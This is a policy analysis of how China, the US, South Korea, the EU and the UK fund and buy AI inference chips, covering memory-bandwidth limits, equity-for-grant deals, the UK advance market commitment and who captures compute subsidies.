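Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals of the AI race?*, describes Sugon 8000, a cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 accelerators. State media call it the first of its size built entirely from Chinese technology. By late August 2026 it had been running for more than a month, and it could reportedly meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if used only for inference. The account comes from the Global Times, a state newspaper, and gives no cost per token to compare with Nvidia's. The cluster is good evidence that Chinese suppliers can assemble machines of this size, but much weaker evidence that the machines are economical.

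China Telecom has issued a tender for about 5,248 AI servers for systems that link chips across many machines. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) presents the purchase as a real-world test of domestic technology. China Telecom would be one of the main operators of the planned national network, so its choice of supplier could influence many later orders.

Security of supply is the stronger argument for the policy. The Nvidia-based projects that Reuters found could face delays or expensive redesigns if the United States tightens its controls. An operator that has adapted its software to Chinese chips is less exposed. Semafor describes the policy as a willingness to give up short-term gains for long-term independence. A government that expects further restrictions could reasonably accept higher costs for some years.

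Relying on Chinese chips also carries supply risks. US restrictions on manufacturing equipment have limited production at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. If SMIC cannot make enough advanced chips, a ban on foreign ones may leave data centres waiting for hardware and widen the gap with American companies. More demand can help a manufacturer justify a new factory, but the factory would still need the restricted equipment.

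### Efficiency, software and rival provinces

An electricity discount gives the largest subsidy to the chip that uses the most power. A discount of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour is worth 0.56 yuan per unit of work on the Chinese chip in the example, but would be worth only 0.40 yuan on a Chinese chip that needed no more energy than Nvidia's. Operators still save money by choosing the more efficient chip, but the discount halves that saving. A fixed payment per unit of useful output would preserve the full incentive to save power, though officials would have to measure that output.

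Converting software is a separate cost, which cheap power offsets only indirectly. Suppose a company needs ten engineers for six months to adapt its programs, costing 3 million yuan in total. If it has 1,000 accelerators and each costs 0.24 yuan an hour less to power than an Nvidia chip, the company recovers the money after about 17 months. A company with 10,000 accelerators needs less than two months. The policy is therefore easier for the largest technology companies to use than for a start-up, even if both get the same electricity price.

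Cities compete on electricity as well as vouchers. The Standard reports that local governments were competing for major data centres with energy subsidies and cash. Jiujiang, a city on the Yangtze in Jiangxi province, offers compute subsidies and electricity awards, and is seeking permission for lower power prices and direct connections to clean energy, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). As with vouchers, a higher offer may only change where a company installs its chips.

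How much the public loses depends partly on where the electricity comes from. A province gives up little by selling wind or solar power cheaply if it would otherwise go unused. But data centres run day and night, and when there is no surplus they may need power from coal plants or batteries, which costs money to supply. Provinces that promise half-price electricity around the clock take on that cost too.

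## Research grants and equity for inference chips

Cheap electricity and purchase subsidies do little to help a start-up that hasn't finished its chip. Nano-core Chip, a Chinese developer of inference chips founded in 2021, plans to begin volume shipments in early 2027, according to TechNode's *AI inference chip startup Nano-core Chip raises over RMB 1 billion* (2026). Companies like this are designing new chips for inference because GPUs are poorly suited to one part of the work.

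### Why memory limits the speed of an answer

A language model answers a question in two stages. The first, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's calculating units busy. The second, called decode, produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory but does only a little arithmetic with each one, so the calculating units spend most of their time waiting for data.

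For a single user, the highest possible speed is therefore:

**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second. Nvidia's H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second, according to Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes if each weight is stored in one byte, so the limit is:

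**3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second**

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* does the same calculation for a model that fills the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory and gets 42. Real systems are slower because chips rarely read memory at full speed and other steps also take time.

Only the weights a model uses for a given token affect this speed limit. Many recent models are divided into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. Mixtral, for example, has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At one byte per weight, its limit on an H100 is about 260 tokens a second. All 46.7 gigabytes still have to be in memory, since the next token may need different experts.

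The chip also rereads a stored record of the conversation, the key-value cache, which grows with every token. For Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes after 128,000. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, which raises the limit for a 70-gigabyte model to 69 tokens a second. If the chip must also read a 43-gigabyte cache, the limit falls to 43 tokens a second.

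### Serving many users together

In batching, a chip uses each weight it reads for several users before reading the next one. A chip serving 100 people reads the 70 gigabytes of weights once to produce 100 tokens, one for each person. As the number of users grows, the arithmetic eventually takes longer than the reading.

Each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion for this model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, enough for roughly 7,100 tokens. Leaving out the cache, the limits are:

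| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Share of arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | Under 1% |
| 10 | 48 | 480 | 7% |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 | 68% |
| 300 | 24 | 7,100 | 100% |

The limit moves from memory to arithmetic at about 148 users, though the figure differs between chips. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts it at 240 for Google's TPU v5e with 16-bit weights and 120 with 8-bit weights.

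In practice the cache makes large batches difficult. Each user has a separate one, so a chip can't read it once for the whole batch. On a single H100, the weights in this example leave only 10 gigabytes free, enough for about seven conversations of 4,000 tokens. Providers therefore spread a model over several chips, but even that may not be enough. The textbook describes a model with 13 billion weights running on eight TPUs. Going from one user to 240 would raise total output less than fivefold, and the caches would need more than 12 times the memory the chips have. If each cache were a fifth of the size, output could rise almost 19-fold.

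A provider can thus serve a few people quickly or many people cheaply. Speed matters more for agents and for models that reason at length, because they may generate thousands of tokens before the user sees a result. Software can also increase speed. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which Epoch AI says can double the speed. A new chip has to outperform GPUs that already use such methods.

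### On-chip memory, in-memory computing and light

The high-bandwidth memory in most leading accelerators is scarce. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the price of this memory per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory became much cheaper until prices surged in 2026. A design that needs less high-bandwidth memory could avoid both the speed limit and the shortage.

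Groq, an American company, keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the processor. Each of its chips can read about 80 terabytes a second, 24 times as much as an H100, but holds only 230 megabytes. Patel and Singh report that running a 70-billion-weight model takes about 576 of these chips, in nine racks, and that each user then gets about 300 tokens a second. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson argue that on-chip memory is not enough by itself, since language models soon outgrew it and both companies later had to add external memory.

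**Computing in or near memory.** Fetching a number from external memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as doing a calculation with it. Some designers therefore put small processors inside the memory chip. This gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the software has to split the model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that rarely need to exchange data. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor on a separate chip next to the memory. This gives only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but the pieces can be about 1,000 times larger.

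**Optical designs.** Light can carry data between chips or do the calculations. Optical links use less energy than electrical ones over the same distance and are much closer to wide use than optical computing. Patel and Singh conclude that optical computing is not ready for the largest models. Links that carry more data don't necessarily speed up answers. Chips generating text exchange many small messages, so Ma and Patterson consider the delay on each message more important than a link's capacity.

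These approaches carry very different risks for a public funder. A new kind of memory could improve existing GPUs even if the start-up behind it never sells a processor, but a new processor needs its own software and customers.

### Four ways to fund a chip before it exists

With a competitive grant, the government chooses research projects from applications and usually pays in stages. Grants suit early research with uncertain results, though officials have to judge technical claims that even specialists dispute.

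Governments can also pay for facilities that many companies share. Chip-design software is expensive, and so is having a factory make a small test batch. The US government planned to share these costs through its National Semiconductor Technology Center, which was to have a design centre and a plant for making prototypes. The centre had signed up 200 companies and universities when the Commerce Department cancelled its $7.4 billion award in August 2025, saying that the non-profit running it had been set up illegally. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the change of plan led to the loss of at least two years and $64.1 million. The department wrote a new charter in April 2026 under which it will run the centre itself, but GAO found no detailed plan for doing so.

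A state investment fund buys shares, often alongside private investors. It can invest far more than a research agency and keep supporting a company as it grows. Private co-investors also provide a second opinion on the company's prospects, although they may be following the state's lead.

The United States now combines grants and investment by asking for shares in return for research money. The department may also ask for royalties, patent licences or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), according to its current call for proposals, issued in September 2025.

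### The US letters of intent

On 29 July 2026 the US Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent to give seven companies up to $874 million under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that funds American chipmaking. The department will take a minority, non-controlling stake in each company.

| Company | Maximum award | Technology | Connection to AI computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links packaged with processors | Moves data between AI chips |
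| Kepler | $245 million | New type of 3D memory | Stores and supplies data for AI chips |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Equipment to stack and connect chips | Helps build larger processors |
| Extropic | $75 million | Thermodynamic sampling units | Does the computation itself |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating materials | Used in connections within and between chips |
| OBSIDIA | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit or malicious parts | Checks the supply chain |
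| Aeluma | $30 million | Base material for lasers and light detectors | Used in optical links |

Only Extropic is developing a processor, and its award is less than 9% of the total. Its chips use random thermal noise to draw samples from probability distributions, a task that takes many steps on an ordinary processor. Electronics360's *Memory, optics, packaging* (2026) suggests the technology could be used for inference in robots and defence. The department's announcement mentions simulation, optimisation and AI, but not language models, so it is unclear whether Extropic's chips could replace GPUs for running chatbots.

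Kepler's memory addresses the bandwidth limit more directly. If it works and factories can make enough of it, Nvidia and its rivals could all use it. In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, Cytera (2026) welcomes this focus on bottlenecks and argues that the United States shouldn't pay to recreate every layer of a global supply chain.

The department said it would examine each company further before turning its letter of intent into a final award. It has since signed the largest award, with GlobalFoundries, as NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reported in December. Quantum-computing companies went through a similar process. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the department signed final awards with five of them in September for up to $775 million, again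 in return for shares. GlobalFoundries was also the largest recipient of the quantum awards.

Companies have received much less than the amounts announced. Congress provided $11 billion for chip research, but the department later cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion. By mid-2026 it had spent $507 million, most of it on the government's own research. GAO found that only $16 million had gone to companies and other recipients whose awards were still active.

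### What the government gets for its money

The value of a grant to a company depends on what it gives up in return:

**subsidy = payment − value of the shares and other rights received**

Suppose the government pays $75 million to a start-up worth $300 million, making the company worth $375 million. If the government takes 20% of the shares, its stake is worth $75 million, so it has invested at the market price and given no subsidy. If it takes 5%, its stake is worth about $19 million and the subsidy is about $56 million. The July announcement didn't disclose the size of any stake, so nobody outside the negotiations can calculate the subsidy for the seven companies.

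At least one earlier deal involved no subsidy by this measure. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the government shares worth $277 million for $277 million in direct funding. Such a deal can still help a company that can't find private investors, or reassure hesitant ones.

SandboxAQ is giving the government non-voting shares in return for $500 million to find new materials for chipmaking, and will pay royalties if the work succeeds (Stan, 2026, *SandboxAQ wins $500M US award to find chip materials*). Since most chip start-ups fail or sell for modest sums, the government needs a few large successes to make up for the losses.

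Owning shares also creates conflicts of interest. The US government writes export rules, buys computers and awards further grants, and it now profits if particular companies do well. Cytera says the new funding avoids permanent state ownership, but the July announcement set no date for selling the stakes.

Taking equity can also leave the government without a way to make a company finish the work a grant was meant to fund, as happened with Intel. In August 2025 the company gave the government 9.9% of its shares, then worth $8.9 billion. In exchange, the government dropped the remaining construction and production milestones from Intel's factory grants and treated its six projects as complete because Intel had already spent enough money. A research grant that lost its technical milestones in the same way would pay for the company's effort even if the chip didn't work.

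### China's challenge programme and state funds

In February 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2025) invited companies and research institutes to work on 22 compute technologies. Applicants needed a recommendation from a provincial authority or a large state-owned company. The ministry selects participants for each task and gives them up to two years. Outside experts then test the results, and the ministry names no more than three winners per task.

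The Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign is mostly about data centres and software. Only one of the listed tasks is to develop a chip, a data-processing unit that manages network traffic and frees other processors for AI work. The other tasks include cooling systems, storage, inspection robots and carbon accounting.

Two of the software tasks could matter a good deal for inference chips. One is to build a platform that lets developers use different makers' chips through a single programming interface. The other is to write software that runs large models across more than 1,000 accelerators of mixed types, with at least six times the useful output. Chinese data centres often have several brands of chip, so better software could get more work from machines they already own.

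The ministry did not specify any prize money. It promised to "coordinate and leverage various resources" for participants and encouraged the recommending authorities to provide funding. A company therefore has to pay for much of the work before it knows what support it will receive, which favours large firms over start-ups.

The third phase of China's national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), more than 50 times the total of the July letters in the United States. The comparison is rough, because the fund covers the whole chip industry over many years. Its earlier phases invested heavily in manufacturers such as SMIC and the memory maker YMTC. In 2025 the Big Fund also helped set up a separate AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan.

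City funds invest in individual chip design companies. Nano-core Chip raised more than 1 billion yuan in October 2026, a month after announcing another round of 1 billion. Hangzhou Capital, which the city government owns, took part in the October round. Nano-core's designs combine processing inside memory with processing near it, and the company has sent its first three to the factory.

### South Korea and the European Union

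South Korea has supported inference chips more directly. In December 2022 its science ministry announced a plan to spend 826 billion won (about $630 million at the time) by 2030 on low-power AI chips for data centres. The plan starts with neural processing units, a type of accelerator made by start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI, and moves on to chips that compute inside memory. South Korea has an advantage in these later chips because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the world's memory.

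The plan also paired chip designers with Korean cloud companies that would run the chips in test data centres. This gives a start-up early users and evidence to show other customers. More recently the government has bought shares. In March 2026 the Korea National Growth Fund, a state fund for strategic industries, co-led a $400 million funding round for Rebellions.

The EU mainly gives grants to groups of companies and research institutes. In 2025 EuroHPC, which runs the EU's shared supercomputers, began a €240 million project called DARE to develop European processors. Axelera AI, a Dutch company, can receive up to €61.6 million of this to build an inference chip that computes inside memory. Other partners are working on a general-purpose processor and an accelerator for scientific computing. The EU's innovation fund also bought shares in Axelera in 2024.

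A project with many partners spreads knowledge across Europe, but it can be slow to adapt to market changes. The Axelera award is about the same size as Extropic's but funds a more conventional chip design.

### Competing with Nvidia and the cloud companies

Even if a start-up receives public money, its competitors can improve their chips while it is still developing its first. The table applies the bandwidth formula to a 70-gigabyte model with one user, using specifications from Patel and Singh.

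| Chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Limit (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 3.35 | 48 |
| Nvidia H200 | 4.8 | 69 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 4.9 | 70 |
| AMD MI300X | 5.3 | 76 |
| Google Ironwood | 7.37 | 105 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | 114 |

A start-up that set out in 2022 to build a chip twice as fast as the H100 would now have a chip slower than the B200. Nvidia also sells complete racks designed to serve large models, and says one Blackwell rack generates about 30 times as many tokens as an equivalent system from the previous generation.

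Nvidia can also buy new ideas from other companies. In December 2025 it licensed Groq's inference technology in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion, about 23 times the combined value of the July letters, and Groq's founder and main engineers moved to Nvidia. The prospect of such a deal may attract private investors to inference start-ups, but a government that funds a start-up to compete with Nvidia could end up strengthening Nvidia.

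The largest cloud companies are difficult customers for a start-up because they design their own chips. Google and Amazon install theirs in their own data centres, so they don't have to win over outside buyers first. Amazon's Project Rainier uses about 500,000 Trainium2 chips to train and run Anthropic's models. Google's next generation reportedly has separate chips for training and inference, so Google would compete more directly with specialised start-ups.

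Software is the other barrier, as it is for Chinese chips, because many developers' tools work best with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD's MI300X can in theory do 1,307 trillion operations a second, more than Nvidia's H100. In independent tests it reached about 620 trillion and was slower than Nvidia's chip, because AMD's software was less mature. Tenstorrent, a smaller American designer, publishes its software openly, but in early 2026 it still had no equivalent to the standard tools for serving many users at once.

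Switching chips is easier for inference than for training in one respect. A company that sells access to a few popular models can adapt them to a new chip without its customers having to change their programs or even know which chip is used. But each new model requires the same work, and a start-up with few engineers will struggle to keep up. China's challenge programme addresses this problem, whereas none of the seven American letters is for software that would help existing models run on new chips.

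A large order can do more for a start-up than a grant. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy inference capacity from Cerebras through 2028 in a deal worth more than $10 billion, over 130 times Extropic's maximum award. Cerebras can use that contract to plan production and persuade suppliers to reserve capacity. Graphcore, a British company whose chips had a lot of on-chip memory, never found enough customers and was sold in 2024. The UK government now plans to be an early customer by promising to buy inference chips that meet its requirements.

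## Buying inference chips before they are ready: the UK commitment

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to purchase a product that isn't ready yet, provided it meets requirements agreed beforehand. The UK government announced one for AI chips in November 2025. In December 2026 it named three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, as suppliers. Their contracts are together worth £146.8 million, and the hardware will go into the next supercomputer of the AI Research Resource (AIRR).

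### How the promise works

A commitment of this kind normally sets out what the product must do, how much the buyer will purchase and at what price. The supplier pays for development and the buyer pays on delivery, so the supplier bears the loss if the product fails.

The promise removes the risk that a start-up builds a working chip and finds no customer. The technical risk remains, so the contract is worth less to the company than its headline price:

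**expected gain = chance of success × (contract price − cost of making the hardware)**

Suppose a start-up has a £50 million contract, would spend £25 million on making the hardware and has an even chance of success. Its expected gain before development costs is £12.5 million. If the chip costs £100 million to develop, the company needs many other customers to justify the project. It also needs investors, because the government pays after most of the spending. A signed order may help it attract both customers and investors.

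The government gets hardware for its money, so only part of the price is a subsidy:

**subsidy = price paid − cost of getting the same work from other hardware**

Buying chips for £50 million is a £10 million subsidy if the same work would cost £40 million on GPUs, but it saves the government £10 million if the work would cost £60 million.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

Economists including Michael Kremer developed the idea of advance purchase commitments for vaccines against diseases that mostly affect poor countries. Drug companies expected low sales in those countries and feared that governments would push the price down to the cost of manufacture once the research was complete. Agreeing on a binding price in advance addresses both problems.

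In 2009 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a pilot for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Suppliers had to offer a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, each supplier received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the supply it promised, paid as a $3.50 bonus on each of its early doses.

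The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year, or 15% of the target, could therefore earn $225 million in bonuses, which would raise the price of its first 64 million doses to $7. It would have to sell the other 236 million at $3.50 or less.

Pfizer and GSK signed up in 2010, and the Serum Institute of India joined in 2020 with a vaccine at $2 a dose. Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in *Advance Market Commitments: Insights from Theory and Experience* (2020) that more than 150 million children had received the vaccines, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the global rate about five years faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

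The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the commitment. Pfizer and GSK had also mostly developed their vaccines before 2009, with rich countries as the main market. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, criticised the scheme for paying large bonuses to companies that already profited from these vaccines. The pilot is fairly good evidence that an advance commitment can speed up the supply of a nearly finished product, but much weaker evidence that one can lead to an invention.

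### Why a chip is harder to specify

A chip has to compete with rivals that improve every year, whereas a vaccine that works against pneumococcus today will probably still be useful in ten years. On Epoch AI's figures, the computation per dollar of Nvidia's leading chips rose by about 60% a year between 2016 and 2022. If that rate continued, a chip that offered twice as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's best in mid-2026 would roughly match Nvidia's newest by early 2028, when the first part of the UK's machine should open.

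The date of the comparison therefore matters. If the contract fixes the standard in 2026, a supplier could meet it and still deliver an unremarkable machine. If the standard rises with the market, the supplier has to promise to beat a chip that has not been released, and investors will have less confidence in the order.

A chip's performance also depends on its software, so a supplier could tune its system for the model in the acceptance test and then struggle with a different one released six months later. A test on several models, including some the supplier hasn't seen, would be fairer to the researchers who will use the machine, but harder to pass.

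There is also no single product to specify. The buyer has to decide how much weight to give speed for each user, total output, energy use and price, and that decision can determine which company wins.

### From £100 million to three contracts

The UK government originally promised up to £100 million in *AI to power national renewal as government announces billions of additional investment*. It said it would be a "first customer" for British start-ups that were struggling to get started without investment. The launch was still subject to due diligence.

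In June 2026 the AI Hardware Plan raised the sum to £150 million and promised to award it that summer. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* said the money was for "novel chips from innovative startups and British firms". Blackman, in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, pointed out that this didn't make clear whether the start-ups had to be British. He concluded that the government had favoured domestic firms in the competition without fully excluding others.

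The awards came on 6 December, several months late, and all three winners are British. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects them to create 450 jobs (*British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support*, 2026). The table shows what is known about each company's finances.

| Company | Product | Known funding | State shareholding |
|---|---|---|---|
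| Fractile | Inference chips, software and complete systems | About £27 million by early 2026, £165 million in May and over £500 million in November | Yes, through the Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank |
| OLIX | A family of inference chips, each for a different part of a model's work | $220 million earlier in 2026, then a nine-figure round announced in the summer | Yes, through the Sovereign AI fund |
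| Lumai | Servers that calculate with light | Just over $10 million in a 2025 round | None announced |

Lumai is probably the riskiest choice technically. Lumai's *UK Government backing marks a pivotal moment for next-generation AI hardware* (2025) claims that its optical system can do up to 50 times as much AI computation for the same energy. Patel and Singh considered optical computing unready for the largest models. Installing Lumai's Iris servers in a public machine would let researchers test how far the technology has come.

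The British scheme is also less open than the vaccine pilot. Any company that met the vaccine standard could join while money remained, which is how the Serum Institute entered ten years after Pfizer and GSK. The UK has already allocated 98% of its £150 million, so a fourth company with a better chip in 2027 would have to wait for a later competition.

### What is public about the contracts

The main published requirement is that the hardware must outperform "current state-of-the-art hardware". The government says advance market commitments rely on technical specifications agreed beforehand, so the contracts presumably contain more precise tests. Business Quarter's *Britain awards £146.8m in AI hardware contracts* (2026) reports that the government has not disclosed how it will divide the money. Most of the other terms do not appear to be public either.

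| Term | Public | Apparently not public |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Must beat the current state of the art | The benchmark, the models used and the date of the comparison |
| Price and quantity | £146.8 million in total | Each company's share and the number of chips or servers |
| Payment | – | The stages, and whether any money comes before delivery |
| Delivery | First phase of the supercomputer, due in early 2028 | The deadline in each contract |
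| Failure | – | Penalties, refunds, extensions and replacement suppliers |

Who bears the risk depends mostly on the payment terms. Suppose the government pays half of a £50 million contract in advance. If the chip fails after the company has spent the money, taxpayers could lose £25 million, which would make the arrangement partly a grant.

Paying part of the price early can make sense because a small company may need to put down deposits for manufacturing and memory long before it can deliver, and banks may not lend against an order that depends on an unproven chip. The government could limit its risk by paying at technical milestones, such as when the first chips come back from the factory and run a test model. Without the payment schedule, nobody outside the negotiations can tell how closely the deal follows the usual principle of payment on delivery.

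The rules for chips that miss their targets are just as important. A chip might arrive a year late or run at 80% of the promised speed. If a strict contract let the government refuse it, a start-up that had planned its finances around the sale could go bankrupt. A more lenient contract would keep the company in business but weaken the reason for setting requirements.

### The machine the chips will join

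The order makes up a fifth of the £750 million budget for AIRR's mixed-chip supercomputer, which is due to be complete in 2030. A further £250 million will pay for more specialised chips.

DSIT expects the first phase to need up to 10 megawatts of power and the complete system 20 to 30. Established chips will form a general-purpose "spine", with separate modules for inference. Software will divide each job among the different chips, so that one kind might train a model while another runs it. DSIT also wants the system to suit AI agents.

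This design limits the damage if a start-up fails, because the government would lose a module but researchers could still use the spine. It also makes the start-ups' task harder, since their hardware has to work with other companies' chips, storage and networks as well as run quickly on its own.

In July 2026 DSIT was still looking for an organisation to host the machine. It asked applicants how they would install, test and operate the new inference hardware, and what experience they had of fixing technical problems with suppliers. A delay to the building or its power supply could delay installation even if the chips are ready on time. The supercomputer planned for Edinburgh is a separate project that also costs £750 million, though some reports place this machine there.

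The government could use the later £250 million purchase to correct mistakes in the first, ordering more of a company's chips if they prove reliable and turning to new suppliers if they don't. It may not have much time to learn, however, because the second phase should open in the 2029–30 financial year and hardware has to be ordered well before that. If the first phase opens in early 2028 and the government places the next orders a year before the second phase opens, it will have between about three months and a little over a year of evidence from real use.

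### Investor, tester and customer

The state had bought shares in two of the three winners before it announced the contracts. The Sovereign AI fund, a £500 million government venture fund, invested in a funding round for OLIX, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fund and the state-owned British Business Bank then joined Fractile's round, which was announced on 11 November, less than four weeks before the contracts. That round valued Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026).

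The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has also set up the Scaling Inference Lab to test chips. The non-profit CommonAI runs the lab, where companies can build complete systems, measure them on realistic work and show the results to investors and large customers. ARIA had already committed £50 million. The government added £20 million in June and raised its contribution to £25 million in December, according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). The government is also spending £9.8 million on the AIRR Foundry, a supercomputer at Durham University on which British companies can demonstrate their hardware.

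The government combined these roles deliberately. The UK's AI Hardware Plan described earlier government support as fragmented and argued that many chip companies get stuck between prototype and first sale, because investors want to see a customer and customers want to see the chip working in a real system. A company can satisfy both if a public lab tests its chip, a public fund invests and the government installs the chip in a public machine. The plan says the Sovereign AI fund will use the lab to check new technologies and find candidates for AIRR.

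Sharing test results can also help the fund avoid investing in a weak design and help the buyer write requirements that are demanding but achievable.

Each decision risks making the next one harder to take impartially. An official who has to judge Fractile's hardware in 2028 will know that rejecting it would reduce the value of the state's shares, embarrass ministers who praised the company and reflect badly on the bodies that chose it. Separate organisations do the testing, investing and buying, which helps, but the Cabinet Office presents their work as one programme to back British firms.

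The government's direct financial conflict of interest is probably small. Computer Weekly reports that the Sovereign AI fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company. At a valuation of £5 billion, £10 million buys 0.2% of Fractile. If a successful test raised the company's value by a tenth, that stake would gain £1 million, much less than the government could lose by accepting poor hardware. The British Business Bank's stake may be larger, but its size isn't public. The political interest in a British success seems a greater threat to impartial judgement than the government's shares.

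Private investors provide some outside scrutiny. Fractile's backers include CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent company and has access to people who know the chip business well. But investors can profit if a company's value rises before its chips work, so their confidence doesn't replace a performance test.

The vaccine pilot separated these decisions more clearly. An independent committee judged whether a vaccine met the commitment's requirements, and the World Health Organization checked its safety and quality. The UK could similarly fix the tests before delivery, ask a body with no role in the investments to run them, and publish the results, including failures. Records of how much researchers use each type of chip would be another check, because computing time is free to them and they have little reason other than curiosity to choose slow or unreliable hardware.

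### Whether the order can change a company's plans

An equal split would give each company about £49 million. For Fractile, that is less than a tenth of the funding round it announced in November, and even the full £146.8 million would be less than a third of that round. Fractile can also spend investors' money on whatever it needs, whereas much of a contract's value goes on making and installing the hardware.

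The timing also suggests that Fractile didn't need the contract to grow. Pratty (2026), in *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations*, reported in February that the company would spend £100 million over three years on its London and Bristol sites and a new engineering facility. Quinn noted that it had raised only about £27 million by then and didn't say where the rest would come from. By the end of the year, Fractile had raised at least £665 million more.

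Ministers announced the commitment before both large funding rounds, so investors may have expected the government to buy Fractile's chips. That expectation could have helped raise the money before any contract existed, but the public record doesn't show whether it did. Investors had other reasons to be interested, including Nvidia's deal with Groq and fast-growing demand for inference.

An equal share of the contracts would be worth about 30% of OLIX's $220 million (about £160 million) funding round, enough to matter for a first production run, though less so after the company's second round. The order could transform Lumai, because a tenth of the total, £14.7 million, would be about twice its 2025 funding round, and having a public customer would let a small company plan production in ways it otherwise could not.

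The government seems to have spent much of the money where private capital was already plentiful. The case for including Fractile and OLIX depends more on what they provide to AIRR and on the evidence later customers get from a working installation. Under the plan, the public order is a first step, and much of the value is expected to come from large data centres in the UK and abroad. Orders for such data centres can be much larger. OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, worth more than $10 billion, is about 50 times the size of all three British contracts combined.

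One commentator quoted by Raconteur argued that the direction of the £1.1 billion plan matters more than its size. That argument is more convincing for skills and testing than for a purchase, because a chip company needs to know the size of an order to decide how many chips to make and how many engineers to hire to support them. A credible prospect of repeat orders from the £250 million fund could influence those decisions more than the first contract, especially if the government publishes what a company must achieve to win a repeat order.

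## Who gains from the subsidy: prices, suppliers and market concentration

The company that receives a compute subsidy may not keep all of it. If a city pays part of what a start-up spends on renting computing power and the data centre then raises its price, some of the public money goes to the data centre. If the data centre uses the extra income to buy more chips, part of the gain goes to Nvidia or Huawei. Economists call this division of the benefit the incidence of the subsidy.

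### How buyers and sellers divide a subsidy

The division depends on how strongly each side responds to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by 1%. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which sellers increase their output when the price they receive rises by 1%. In a competitive market, where nobody is large enough to set the price, a small subsidy divides like this:

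**buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

Buyers and sellers of compute share the subsidy, and the side that responds less to price gets more of it. McGraw Hill's *Elasticity and tax incidence* derives the formula for a tax, and the same steps work for a subsidy. The buyer's saving and the seller's gain on each GPU-hour must add up to the subsidy, and the extra hours sold must equal the extra hours rented. If sellers respond ten times as strongly as buyers, the price they receive needs to change only a tenth as much as the price buyers pay to produce the same number of extra hours. Buyers therefore get ten-elevenths of the subsidy, and sellers get one-eleventh.

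In this theory, it doesn't matter whether the government pays the supplier or the user. Shenzhen pays the supplier and Shanghai usually refunds the user, but the same subsidy rate should lead to the same final prices. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces the result for taxes to Jenkin's work in the early 1870s, and Cowen and Tabarrok's textbook applies it to subsidies. In practice, who receives the subsidy still matters, because a start-up that can't pay the full bill in advance may not rent at all.

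### Scarce chips and idle machines

Suppose an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the government pays 30 cents towards every hour that anyone rents, and the demand elasticity is 1. The supply elasticity might be 0.1 when chips are scarce, because their owners have few spare hours to sell, and 10 when data centres are half empty. These elasticities are illustrative.

| | Scarce chips | Idle data centres |
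|---|---|---|
| Buyers' share of the subsidy | 9% | 91% |
| Fall in the price buyers pay | 3 cents | 27 cents |
| Rise in the price sellers receive | 27 cents | 3 cents |
| Increase in hours rented | 0.9% | 9% |
| Public cost of each extra hour | $33 | $3.60 |

During a shortage, the government in this example spends eleven times the market price on each extra hour, because it also subsidises all the hours users would have rented anyway.

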